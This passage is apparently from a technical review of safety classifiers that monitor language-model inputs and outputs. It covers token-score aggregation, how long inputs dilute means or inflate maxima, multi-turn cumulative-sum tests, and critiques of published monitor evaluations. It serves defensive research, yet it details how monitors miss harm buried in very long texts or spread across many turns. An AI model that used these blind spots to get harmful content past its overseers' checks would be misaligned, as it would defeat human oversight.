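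### Forecasts from the model's activations

*AERIC* (2026) presents a much smaller monitor that takes the guarded model's activations as input. It aims to catch implicit harm, such as medical advice that sounds supportive but is dangerous. Its hazard score comes from a linear probe with a label that covers the last tokens before the harm:

$$z_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0 \le o-t \le 16\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

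Here *o* is the position where harm begins, taken from FineHarm's sentence labels. If *o* is 60, tokens 44 to 60 are labelled 1 and all others, including the harmful text from token 61 on, are labelled 0. Any error in the sentence labels therefore moves the whole window.

Two more linear probes adjust the hazard score. One detects safe or supportive text, and the monitor subtracts its score so that an emotional but appropriate reply doesn't trigger it. The other is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, and adds to the score when the activations have moved in the unsafe direction. The monitor then smooths the total using an EMA with a weight of 0.3, equivalent to a window of about six tokens. The three probes have 387 learned parameters in total. In a speed test, the monitor increased response time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

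On two collections of implicitly harmful replies, *AERIC* reports AUROCs of 0.714 and 0.858 with Qwen3-8B as the guarded model. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.683 and 0.822, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both collections. These results are weak evidence about forecasting because they use the smoothed score at the end of each complete reply, when the hazard label is usually 0 for both harmful and harmless texts. The hazard score alone reached 0.684 and 0.687, and most of the gain on the second collection came from the probe for supportive text.

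A second experiment tested how early the AERIC monitor fires. Qwen3-8B, instructed not to refuse, answered 320 harmful requests. AERIC fired within the first 64 tokens on 64% of the answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 11%. But AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe texts in a calibration set, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in decision rule. The test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often either monitor would raise false alarms on them.

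The monitor fired on 57.5% of the requests within eight tokens, nearly nine-tenths of the total it reached by token 64. Eight tokens reveal little about the reply, and the activations also contain information about the request, so the monitor may largely be recognising harmful requests. The experiment also counts every trigger as a success without checking whether the reply went on to cause harm. If Qwen3-8B gave vague or harmless answers to some requests, Qwen3Guard-Stream was correct not to flag them.

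### Whether to stop before the harm appears

The methods can give opposite labels to the same token. The table traces a harmful reply whose opening and closing sentences are harmless. The StreamGuard values before the harm are invented.

| Position in the reply | FineHarm | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard | AERIC hazard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens before the harm | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
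| 5 tokens before the harm | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| First harmful word | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 | 1 |
| A later "the" in the harmful sentence | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 | 0 |
| Harmless closing sentence | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 | 0 |

Forecasting can let a monitor stop a reply before any harm appears. A detector of present harm can act only after some harm has appeared, and the operator can't take back words the user has already seen. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast leads to mistaken stops. Of the replies stopped at a forecast risk of 30%, seven in ten would have been harmless, and users would see those replies cut off partway through.

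How much a forecast is worth depends on what waiting would cost. Let *q* be the forecast risk, *h* the damage done by the harmful words that appear before a detector stops the reply, and *c* the cost of cutting off a harmless reply. Stopping now is better than waiting if:

$$q\,h > (1-q)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h > \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

At a risk of 30%, stopping is justified only if the first harmful words would do more than 2.3 times as much damage as a mistaken stop. At 90%, they need to do only about a ninth as much damage as a mistaken stop. The first sentence of a long set of instructions is often useless without the rest, so waiting does little harm. A single sentence that encourages suicide or reveals someone's address may do its damage at once, which makes an early stop much more valuable. If the detector might miss the harm entirely, *h* also has to include that risk.

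Harm already in the text is easier to check than a forecast of harm. A reviewer can look at the words that triggered a detector and decide whether they are harmful, and a developer can add the corrected example to the training data. When a monitor stops a reply because of a forecast, the model never writes the words that would have justified the stop. An operator can still check the forecasts by letting the model finish a random sample of the stopped replies without showing them to the user. If the monitor gave these replies an 80% chance of becoming harmful and only half of them do, its forecasts are too high.

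## When the deployed rule or the input length differs from training

Developers train a monitor on a fixed set of texts, but operators often use it under other conditions. The deployed system may combine scores with a different rule from the one in the training loss. Its inputs may be a hundred times longer than any training text. It may also stop a reply at the first score above the threshold, while the training loss averaged over every position in finished texts. Any of these differences can make a monitor that did well in its developer's tests miss nearly all attacks or flag most harmless texts.

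### When one score stops the reply

An invented example shows how an average loss can favour the worse monitor. Two classifiers score harmless replies of 400 tokens, and the operator stops a reply at the first probability above 50%. One classifier gives every token a probability of 5%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.051, and it never triggers a stop. The other gives 399 tokens a probability of 1% and one token 90%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.016, but it triggers a stop on every reply.

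The cumulative maximum and the softmax-weighted loss, described earlier, both reduce this mismatch because they heavily penalize a single high score in a harmless text. A classifier trained only on complete texts has a further problem in streaming use, where it must score unfinished ones.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false alarms this causes by running several published monitors on growing portions of each reply. A safe reply counted as falsely flagged if the monitor flagged any portion of it. On the paper's own test set, where replies include the model's written reasoning, WildGuard-7B falsely flagged 45% of safe replies. On complete replies, which it was built for, it had an F1 score of 95.4%. If about half of the test replies were harmful, that score implies a false positive rate of at most about 10%, so most of the false alarms must have come from repeatedly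 judging unfinished replies.

The increase was probably smaller on ordinary replies. On four outside collections, WildGuard-7B falsely flagged between 6% and 26% of safe replies at some point. Yu and colleagues trained their own monitor on both complete replies and replies cut off at sentence boundaries, and its false positive rate per reply averaged 7.4% over all five collections. Their monitor had an advantage on their own test set, which resembles its training data. On three of the four outside collections, Llama Guard 4 raised fewer false alarms than their monitor but found harm later.

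Li and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on complete replies and then applied it to partial ones. They attribute the drop to this difference between training and use.

### How length dilutes a mean

Suppose that a text of *T* tokens contains *m* harmful tokens with an average logit of *H*, and that the others average −*B*. The mean is:

$$s = -B + \frac{m}{T}(H+B)$$

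A harmful passage of *m* tokens with logits of *H*, in a text of *T* tokens whose other logits are −*B*, raises the mean logit by *m*(*H* + *B*)/*T*. The effect is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the text. For example, if a passage has 200 tokens with logits of 4 and the other tokens have logits of −4, the passage raises the mean by 0.16 in a text of 10,000 tokens and by 0.0018 in a text of 900,000. A monitor that compares the mean with a threshold of 0 can flag this passage only in texts shorter than 400 tokens.

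Lowering the threshold extends the range somewhat, but harmless texts also differ in their average scores. A chemistry lecture will usually score higher than a cake recipe. If the average scores of harmless texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, no threshold can detect a difference of 0.0018.

An attention-weighted average has the same weakness unless the harmful tokens get enough weight. If each of them has *r* times the weight of a harmless token, the text scores above 0 when:

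$$r\,m\,H > (T-m)\,B$$

For the passage above, *r* has to exceed 49 in a text of 10,000 tokens and 4,499 in a text of 900,000. Training on texts of up to 10,000 tokens does not require a probe to reach the larger ratio.

### How length adds false alarms to a maximum

A maximum avoids dilution but gathers false alarms as the text grows. If a harmless token scores above the threshold with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a harmless text is:

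$$P = 1-(1-r)^T$$

At *r* = 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example, the monitor flags 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and 99.995% of those of a million tokens. To flag only 1% of the million-token texts, *r* would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

How far the threshold has to rise depends on how quickly high scores become rare. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, which may be tolerable. If each additional logit only halves the share of harmless scores above the threshold, it has to rise by 10 logits, and the monitor will probably miss most real harm.

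Real token scores are correlated, so a passage that triggers one false hit often triggers twenty. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of hits, but it gathers them into fewer texts. If hits come in independent clusters of *c* on average, the chance of a false flag is roughly:

$$P \approx 1-e^{-rT/c}$$

With clusters of 20, the monitor flags 0.05% of texts with 1,000 tokens and 39% of those with a million, so clustering delays the rise in false positives but doesn't prevent it. Whatever the correlation, *P* is between *r* and *rT*, which for a million tokens means anywhere from 0.001% to 100%. A developer therefore has to measure the false positive rate at each length.

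Subject matter also makes these estimates harder. If a classifier raises false alarms only in passages about toxicology, a cookbook won't trigger one, however long it is. But a long collection of files is more likely than a short message to contain such a passage.

Very short texts cause the opposite problem. A rule that needs five hits in a row can't flag a three-token reply, yet "Yes, it's safe" can be a dangerous answer to a question about mixing medicines. For its English model, *HaloGuard 2.0* considered only rules that could flag a harmful reply of one to three tokens. The chosen rule stops a reply when one token reaches a probability of 97.5% or two in a row reach 70%. The paper notes that overall F1 scores hide this failure because few test sets contain many short harmful replies. If 1% of the harmful replies in a test are that short, missing all of them lowers recall by at most one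 percentage point.

### The same probe with a different rule

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues show that changing the rule can help even when the probe's weights stay the same. They fitted a linear probe to the training prompts' activations, averaged over all tokens in each prompt. At test time, they scored prompts with either the same average or the maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA) over the tokens.

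The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts. Roughly 4,000 were dangerous biology questions the researchers had disguised, and the rest came from people who had tried to get past an earlier system. The probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier when its scores were combined with the mean, but with the EMA it did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the largest model. That is a large gain for a change that needs no retraining.

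A probe trained on mean activations may be unsuitable for scoring single tokens. For a linear probe, the score of the mean activation equals the mean of the token scores, so training controls only that mean, and large positive and negative token scores can cancel out. For example, if token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, their mean over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by penalising large weights 100 times as strongly as they did for probes on a single final token. They explain that single-token scores vary much more than means, and that a weaker penalty can cause numerical problems.

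The researchers measured how well each rule ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The results therefore don't show that a threshold chosen for the mean would work for the EMA, and there is no reason to expect it would. The researchers also didn't train a probe with the EMA, so using the same rule in training and deployment might have improved the results further.

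### Short training texts and million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* contains the most detailed published test of input length. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only the user's input, not the model's replies. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training texts were short, and the short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

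The long harmless texts combined coding requests from real users with related open-source code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long attack contained a harmful request at the start of such code, at the end, or just before the last of several code collections. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 812 long harmless texts and 231 long attacks.

The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, then used short validation texts to choose the best one and set its threshold. The table shows the share of texts that each probe got wrong. MultiMax sums the maxima of several heads, and rolling attention takes the highest attention-weighted average of any 10-token window.

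| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Short harmless texts flagged | Long harmless texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Mean | Maximum of EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
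| MultiMax, 20 heads | MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% |

Results on short texts barely predict results on long ones. The mean and the EMA perform similarly on short texts, but on long ones the mean misses nearly every attack, while the EMA misses fewer than one in fifty.

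This comparison also helps explain the failure. Both probes learned from means, so the EMA could catch the long attacks only if the harmful tokens still had high scores among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The averaging hid those scores. The attention-weighted average failed in the same way, which fits the calculation above. One passage in the paper says this probe flagged too many long texts, but in the results it flagged no harmless ones and missed most attacks.

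Replacing the mean with the EMA raised false positives on long texts from 0.5% to 13.55%. Switching an attention-trained probe to MultiMax at test time had a larger effect. The probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless texts. If the rule were an ordinary maximum and token scores were independent, a rate of one false hit per 1.6 million tokens would be enough to flag that many.

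The attention-weighted loss probably contributed to these false positives. Training adjusts each token's value score in proportion to the token's attention weight. If a harmless token has a high value score but a weight of only 0.0001, training hardly corrects the score. MultiMax ignores the weights, so the token's high score can determine the verdict. When the researchers also trained with MultiMax, the loss acted directly on each head's highest score, and the false positive rate on long texts fell to 7.76%.

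However, the size of this improvement depends heavily on how the researchers chose each probe's starting point and threshold. In an appendix, they gave missed attacks one-fifth as much weight when making these choices. False positives on long texts then fell to 3.82% for the attention-trained probe and 3.33% for the one trained with MultiMax, while misses rose to 2.16% and 3.90%, respectively. At these settings, training with MultiMax had no clear advantage on long texts.

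A maximum over very many tokens is typically this sensitive. Nearly every long text has a few scores close to the threshold, so a small change can move a large share of the texts across it. Someone who chooses the threshold on short texts can't tell where these scores lie.

MultiMax with 20 heads used the same rule in training and testing, but it still flagged 82% of harmless long texts, or 23% with the thresholds from the appendix. This may be because every head's maximum rises with text length. If a head's scores are independent and normally distributed, its expected maximum is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 4.9 for a million. Between those lengths, the sum of 10 heads' maxima rises by about 16 standard deviations of a single head, and the sum of 20 by about 32.

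Another result in the paper supports this explanation. When tested with MultiMax, a rolling-attention probe trained with 20 heads flagged 6.53% of the harmless long texts, compared with 1.85% for the usual version. The 20-head probe flagged only 1.0% when tested with the rolling rule. However, MultiMax probes varied a lot between random starting points, so the 82% figure may partly reflect an unlucky starting point.

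Rolling attention had the best balance of errors on long texts among the probes in the table, and the researchers selected it for further experiments. High scores have to be close together to raise a window's average, and text outside the window can't dilute them. Replacing this rule with MultiMax at test time made little difference with the usual number of heads, so changing the rule isn't always harmful.

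The two error rates are imprecise because they are based on only 10 false alarms among the 812 harmless texts and 7 misses among the 231 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 6%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because several test texts may share the same harmful request. All the long texts consisted mainly of code, so the results may not carry over to novels, legal files or a model's own replies.

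Some of the difficulty with long inputs is unrelated to aggregation. The researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, to classify each text. It read the whole prompt and gave a single answer, so there were no token scores to combine, yet it missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

### Training on long texts

The same researchers also trained an attention probe on long texts. It flagged 1.17% of harmless long texts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, and it still did well on short texts. An attention-weighted average can therefore handle a million tokens if its training includes texts that long. Neither percentage matches a whole number of the 812 harmless texts or 231 attacks, so the researchers apparently tested this probe on a somewhat different set. That makes its small lead over rolling attention weak evidence that it is better.

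Training on long texts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations didn't fit into the specialised processors' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Gemini's dimensions aren't public, but if a layer has 4,096 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, that layer's activations for a single million-token text fill about 8 gigabytes.

The resources this training requires matter more when a developer trains many probes. Probes are small, so a single final run may be manageable, but trying 100 starting points for every design is harder. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to test about 2,500 designs.

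The researchers argue that a better architecture can make long training texts unnecessary. They cite rolling attention and the best design from AlphaEvolve, which flagged 1.72% of harmless long texts and missed 4.76% of long attacks. Rolling attention is the cleaner evidence because AlphaEvolve's search used some long texts to compare designs. Its final design was therefore selected partly for doing well on long texts, even though the researchers trained the probe itself on short ones.

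When the researchers trained and tested probes on short public datasets, with no change in length between training and testing, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-attention probe 0.979. The tasks and the model were different, but a developer who relied on this test would have chosen the attention probe, the kind that missed 88% of the long attacks.

### Training with a window, deploying an EMA

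The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude has a milder mismatch. They trained it with the sliding window mean (SWiM) over 16 tokens but used an exponential moving average (EMA) when running it. They did not try training with an EMA, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

Their tests used the EMA, so the attack success rate of about 1.4% already includes any loss from the switch. Nobody has shown whether training with the EMA would have lowered that rate. The loss is probably small, since an EMA with a matched weight smooths the scores about as much as the window does. Going from a mean over the whole text to a maximum is a much larger change.

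Even so, the two rules can disagree. Suppose that harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones score 2, and that the EMA has the matched weight of 2/17:

| Length of harmful passage | Highest window mean | Highest EMA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| 16 tokens | 2.00 | 1.19 |

Only the EMA flags the shorter passage at a threshold of 0, and only the window flags the longer one at a threshold of 1.5. A developer can choose a new threshold so that both rules flag the same share of harmless texts, but no single threshold will make them give the same verdict on every text.

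Training and deployment also differ at the start of a text. The training loss left out the first 15 positions of most texts, while an EMA gives a score from the first token. This hardly matters if the average has been running since the start of the user's message, but it could matter if the system resets the average when the reply begins.

A direct comparison would require training one probe with each rule and testing both probes with both rules, using a separate threshold for each combination. The experiment would take little compute, because computing an EMA during training takes only a few arithmetic operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how either rule behaves on a text of a million tokens. The experiment should therefore also include longer texts.

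### Finding a mismatch before release

A developer can start by writing out the complete training and deployment calculations side by side. Each should state which tokens the classifier reads, which positions it scores, whether the system averages logits or probabilities, the starting value, the aggregation rule and the stopping condition. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for models that handle text and images, shows why the scored positions matter. The deployed monitor can save computation by scoring only a sample of the tokens, but the paper's analysis of how early it intercepts harm uses the scores at every token. With sampling, the monitor may therefore intercept harm later than the paper reports.

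The developer should run stored texts through both the research code and the deployed system and compare the two verdicts on each text. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete system because they found that infrastructure bugs can create effective ways to bypass a classifier.

Overall accuracy can hide changed verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes and tested them after changing only the numerical precision or the number of texts the model processed at once. Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed on prompts. The figure was 2.8% on generated text, mostly because rounding differences led the model to write different words. When the words stayed the same, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed.

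The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, so the exact rates may not apply to safety monitors. The result still suggests giving both systems the same recorded tokens, since otherwise a difference in the generated text can look like a fault in the monitor. Rounding may cause disagreements close to the threshold, while large differences in score usually point to a bug or a different formula.

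Once the code matches, the developer should score the same texts with the training rule and the deployed rule, without changing the classifier's weights. The developer should then use harmless texts to set a threshold for each rule, and read the texts that the two rules classify differently. If the deployed rule raises many more false alarms, retraining with that rule in the loss may help.

Developers should test the effect of input length separately. One way is to place the same harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end of harmless texts of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, with the threshold fixed. They should also run the harmless texts alone and include harmful replies of only a few tokens. If misses rise with length, the token scores can help find the cause. If the passage gets the same token scores as it did alone, the aggregation rule has diluted them. If they have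 fallen, the classifier probably needs training on long texts.

The harmless texts should be natural documents where possible, because pasting unrelated files together may create unusual scores at the joins. The test also needs many of them. If a monitor flags none of 812 independent texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 long texts with no flags.

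Before letting the monitor stop anything, the operator can run it on live traffic and record what it would have done. The operator should break down the flag rate by length. Suppose 1% of exchanges are very long, and the monitor flags 3% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall rate would be only about 0.05%, even though the monitor would cut off three in every hundred very long exchanges.

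## Combining scores across the turns of a conversation

A user can spread a harmful project over many messages so that no single exchange deserves a flag, as with the questions about a clinic and a car's owner in the first section. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) call this pattern conversational risk accumulation. They define it as a case where the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scored alone falls below the threshold, and a score that takes earlier turns into account would exceed its own threshold. A turn here means one exchange, although some papers count each message as a turn.

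Harm can build up in several ways. A user may collect the parts of a forbidden procedure one at a time, or facts about a person that together reveal where that person lives. In other conversations, the subject shifts gradually, or repeated requests make the model less likely to refuse. The information the user has gathered so far matters in the first two cases, and the direction of change matters in the others.

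*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) uses the term "support turns" for earlier turns whose details the user later reuses or combines to complete the harm. Its labelling instructions warn against simply picking every turn that looks risky. Support turns are a problem for any rule that only combines scores, because a support turn may score as low as small talk, and the rule can't recover information that the score left out.

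### Scoring each turn alone or rereading the conversation

A monitor can either score each turn separately and combine the scores, or rerun the classifier on the whole conversation after every turn. The second design lets the classifier connect a question in turn 15 with an answer in turn 3, but it requires more computation. If each turn has 300 tokens, scoring 20 turns separately means processing 6,000 tokens, while rereading the conversation after each turn means processing 63,000. For 100 turns, the figures are 30,000 and about 1.5 million. A classifier that processes text strictly in order can avoid most of the extra computation by storing its intermediate results and processing only the new turn.

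Sometimes the cheaper design, which scores each exchange separately, is good enough. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots in mental health conversations, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each reply together with the user message before it. The average of these ratings closely tracked ratings of the complete conversations. However, an average that tracks closely across many conversations can still be far off on the few where the harm comes from the combination of turns.

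### Two conversations of 20 turns

Suppose a classifier scores each turn of two 20-turn conversations between 0 and 1. In the first, every turn scores 0.4. In the second, one turn scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. The first conversation might be a slow attempt to assemble something dangerous, and the second might contain a single alarming request.

The mean, the maximum and noisy-OR work as they did for tokens. The cumulative sum, usually called CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a reference value *k*, and never lets the total fall below zero:

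$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here *x*ₜ is the score of turn *t*. With *k* = 0.3, each turn of the first conversation adds 0.1. The alarming turn in the second adds 0.6, and the next two harmless turns bring the total back to zero.

| Rule | 20 turns at 0.4 | One turn at 0.9, 19 at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.045 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.99996 | 0.9 |
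| Highest cumulative sum, reference value 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The maximum ranks the second conversation as far more suspicious, while the other three rules rank the first higher. Noisy-OR gives both a high score, but it would also give 0.88 to a harmless conversation with 20 turns that each score 0.1. The cumulative sum stays at zero for that harmless conversation.

With a threshold of 1, the cumulative sum flags the first conversation at turn 10 and never flags the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches both, and flags the first at turn 5, but then a single false alarm with a score of 0.9 would flag a harmless conversation. Running an exchange-level rule alongside the cumulative sum, each with its own threshold, is usually better.

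The result depends heavily on the reference value *k*. The first conversation's cumulative score stays at zero with *k* = 0.4 and ends at 4.0 with *k* = 0.2. At *k* = 0.3, a harmless conversation whose turns average 0.32 gains 0.02 per turn and crosses a threshold of 1 after 50 turns.

### The sequential tests behind the cumulative sum

The theory begins with Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which introduced the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses as observations arrive. In the notation of the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, the likelihood ratio after *n* observations is:

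$$\lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

For a monitor, *f*₁ gives the probability of a score in harmful conversations and *f*₀ gives its probability in harmless ones. The test stops and returns "harmless" if the ratio falls to a lower bound, stops and returns "harmful" if it rises to an upper bound, and continues while the ratio is between the two. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

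*Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a teaching text, explains that if the conversation is harmless, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, no matter how many observations follow. An upper bound of 100 would therefore limit false flags to 1% of harmless conversations.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a mild warning on 10% of turns in harmless conversations and on 30% of turns in harmful ones. Each warning multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each turn without one multiplies it by 0.78. Five warnings in a row give a ratio of 243, which passes the bound of 100. But warnings are usually more spread out, and a harmful conversation needs about 30 turns on average to reach the bound. Many attacks end long before that, so even a good combination rule can miss them when each turn's score carries little information.

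Wald's test also assumes that the same hypothesis holds from the first turn to the last. If a user chats harmlessly for 50 turns before moving to something dangerous, those turns count as evidence of harmlessness, and later warnings have to outweigh them. In the example, this would delay detection by about 38 turns.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, published in 1954 for industrial inspection, solves this problem. It adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, so a long harmless opening cannot offset later signs of harm. If harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, each logarithm is proportional to the score minus the midpoint of the two averages. A reference value of 0.3 therefore fits a classifier whose scores average 0.2 on harmless turns and 0.4 on harmful ones.

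The last time the total was zero is also a standard estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to locate suspicious text within a prompt. In a conversation, a human reviewer could use it to decide where to start reading.

With the floor at zero, each return to zero gives a harmless conversation another chance of a false alarm, so Wald's guarantee for conversations of any length no longer applies. If false alarms occur on average once every 1,000 turns, about 2% of harmless 20-turn conversations and 10% of harmless 100-turn conversations will trigger one.

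### What conversations do to the assumptions

The standard version of Wald's test requires observations to be independent and follow the same distribution, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. Conversations rarely satisfy either condition. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for signs of psychological risk, and found that a risk factor in one reply tended to recur in the next and that different factors tended to appear together.

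This dependence makes the tests overconfident. If a nurse discusses an overdose case for five turns and each turn triggers a warning, the likelihood ratio reaches 243, even though all five warnings have the same innocent cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each score depends on the earlier ones. A monitor could predict each score from the previous turns and add up only the amounts above the predictions. But a persistent attack also makes high scores predictable, so this correction can remove real evidence.

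The tests also need a baseline of normal scores. The first few turns of the same conversation are a poor baseline if trouble starts immediately. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in monitoring the quality of a model's reasoning, which began to decline at turn 1. In one of its replays, the best detector raised an alarm after the change in only 6.7% of cases, and switching to a cumulative sum did not change the conclusion. A safety monitor can instead take its baseline from other people's harmless conversations, ideally on similar subjects.

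*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attacks that develop over several turns. Before each reply, a small network uses Qwen2.5-7B's activations to estimate the risk. The monitor converts this estimate to a logit, subtracts the average logit for harmless conversations and adds the difference to a cumulative sum. When the sum is high but below the alarm threshold, another network simulates the next three turns twice, once with user messages from attacks and once with harmless messages. If the two simulations differ enough, the monitor raises an alarm early.

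Yan and colleagues tested it on XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 attack conversations that average around five turns. GPT-4o wrote harmless conversations on the same topics for comparison. The table shows what happened when they removed the cumulative sum:

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average warning before the first harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
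| Without the cumulative sum | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the cumulative sum is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without it, which raised more false alarms, also caught more attacks and caught them earlier, much as any monitor would with a lower threshold. The two versions' F1 scores were nearly equal (0.891 and 0.879). Comparing them at the same false positive rate per conversation would show whether accumulation helps or only makes the monitor flag less often.

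The choice of reference value may cause trouble in longer conversations. Yan and colleagues set it to the harmless average and expect the total to stay near zero in harmless conversations. But because the total can't fall below zero, it tends to drift upward even when it is equally likely to rise or fall. If harmless logits vary independently around the average, the total will average 1.3 standard deviations after 5 turns, 3.0 after 20 and 7.4 after 100. A reference value somewhat above the harmless average would pull the total back down.

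SafeDream also combines the two designs in a way that can count evidence twice. The activations at each turn reflect the whole conversation so far, so an alarming message in turn 3 may also raise the scores of turns 4, 5 and 6, and the cumulative sum adds all of them. If a classifier rereads the conversation at each turn, its latest score already includes the earlier evidence, so a builder should compare using that score alone with summing the whole series before choosing the sum.

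### Peak and persistence in "Peak + Accumulation"

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) presents a much simpler rule for software that sits between an application and a language model, which may have to decide within a millisecond, without running another model. The software searches each user message for phrases in several categories, such as claims of special authority or attempts to assign the model a new role. Each category has a fixed weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1.

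Corll starts by objecting to weighted averages. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5, whether the conversation has 4 turns or 40, so with a threshold of 0.7 a user could continue indefinitely without being flagged. This is correct, but Corll goes too far in claiming that such a conversation scores the same as one with a single suspicious turn. The paper's own weights rise from 1 on the first turn to 2 on the last. With those weights, a four-turn conversation that scores 0.5 on the last turn and 0 on the others averages 0.17. A lower threshold would separate the two conversations.

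The proposed score has three main parts:

$$s = \min\Bigl(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + b\Bigr)$$

The first part is the highest turn score. The second increases with persistence, where *m* of the *n* turns match some phrase. The third increases with diversity, where *c* is the number of different categories matched. The term *b* stands for two bonuses, 0.2 if scores keep rising over at least three turns and 0.7 if the user repeatedly sends nearly the same message. The software blocks a request if the total reaches 0.7.

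Four turns that score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is enough for a block. If only the last of four turns matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.41. In the earlier example, the conversation with every turn at 0.4 would score 0.85 if all its turns match the same category. A turn can reach 0.9 only by matching at least two categories, so the conversation with a single turn at 0.9 also earns points for diversity. It reaches the maximum of 1, and the rule flags both conversations.

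The persistence term is also an average, the share of turns that match, so it doesn't accumulate over a conversation. A conversation of 4 turns that all match at 0.5 scores 0.95, and so does one of 40. Harmless turns lower the share. If only 4 of 20 turns match at 0.5, the score is 0.59 and the request passes. The rule is stricter in short conversations. Corll's software starts scoring at the second user message, and two messages that each match a category with a weight of 0.3 already score 0.75.

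Corll tested the rule on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It caught 534 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 harmless conversations (1.20%). About four in five flags were correct, but attacks made up 5.5% of the test set. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 7% of flags would be correct if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack.

The larger problem is that most attack turns contained the kind of phrase the detector looks for. Nine attacks were written by hand. Corll made the other 579 by extracting sentences in four of the detector's own categories from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and assembling them into conversations. The 90.8% therefore mainly measures how often known matches add up to more than 0.7 under the formula, and is weak evidence of how many real attacks contain such phrases.

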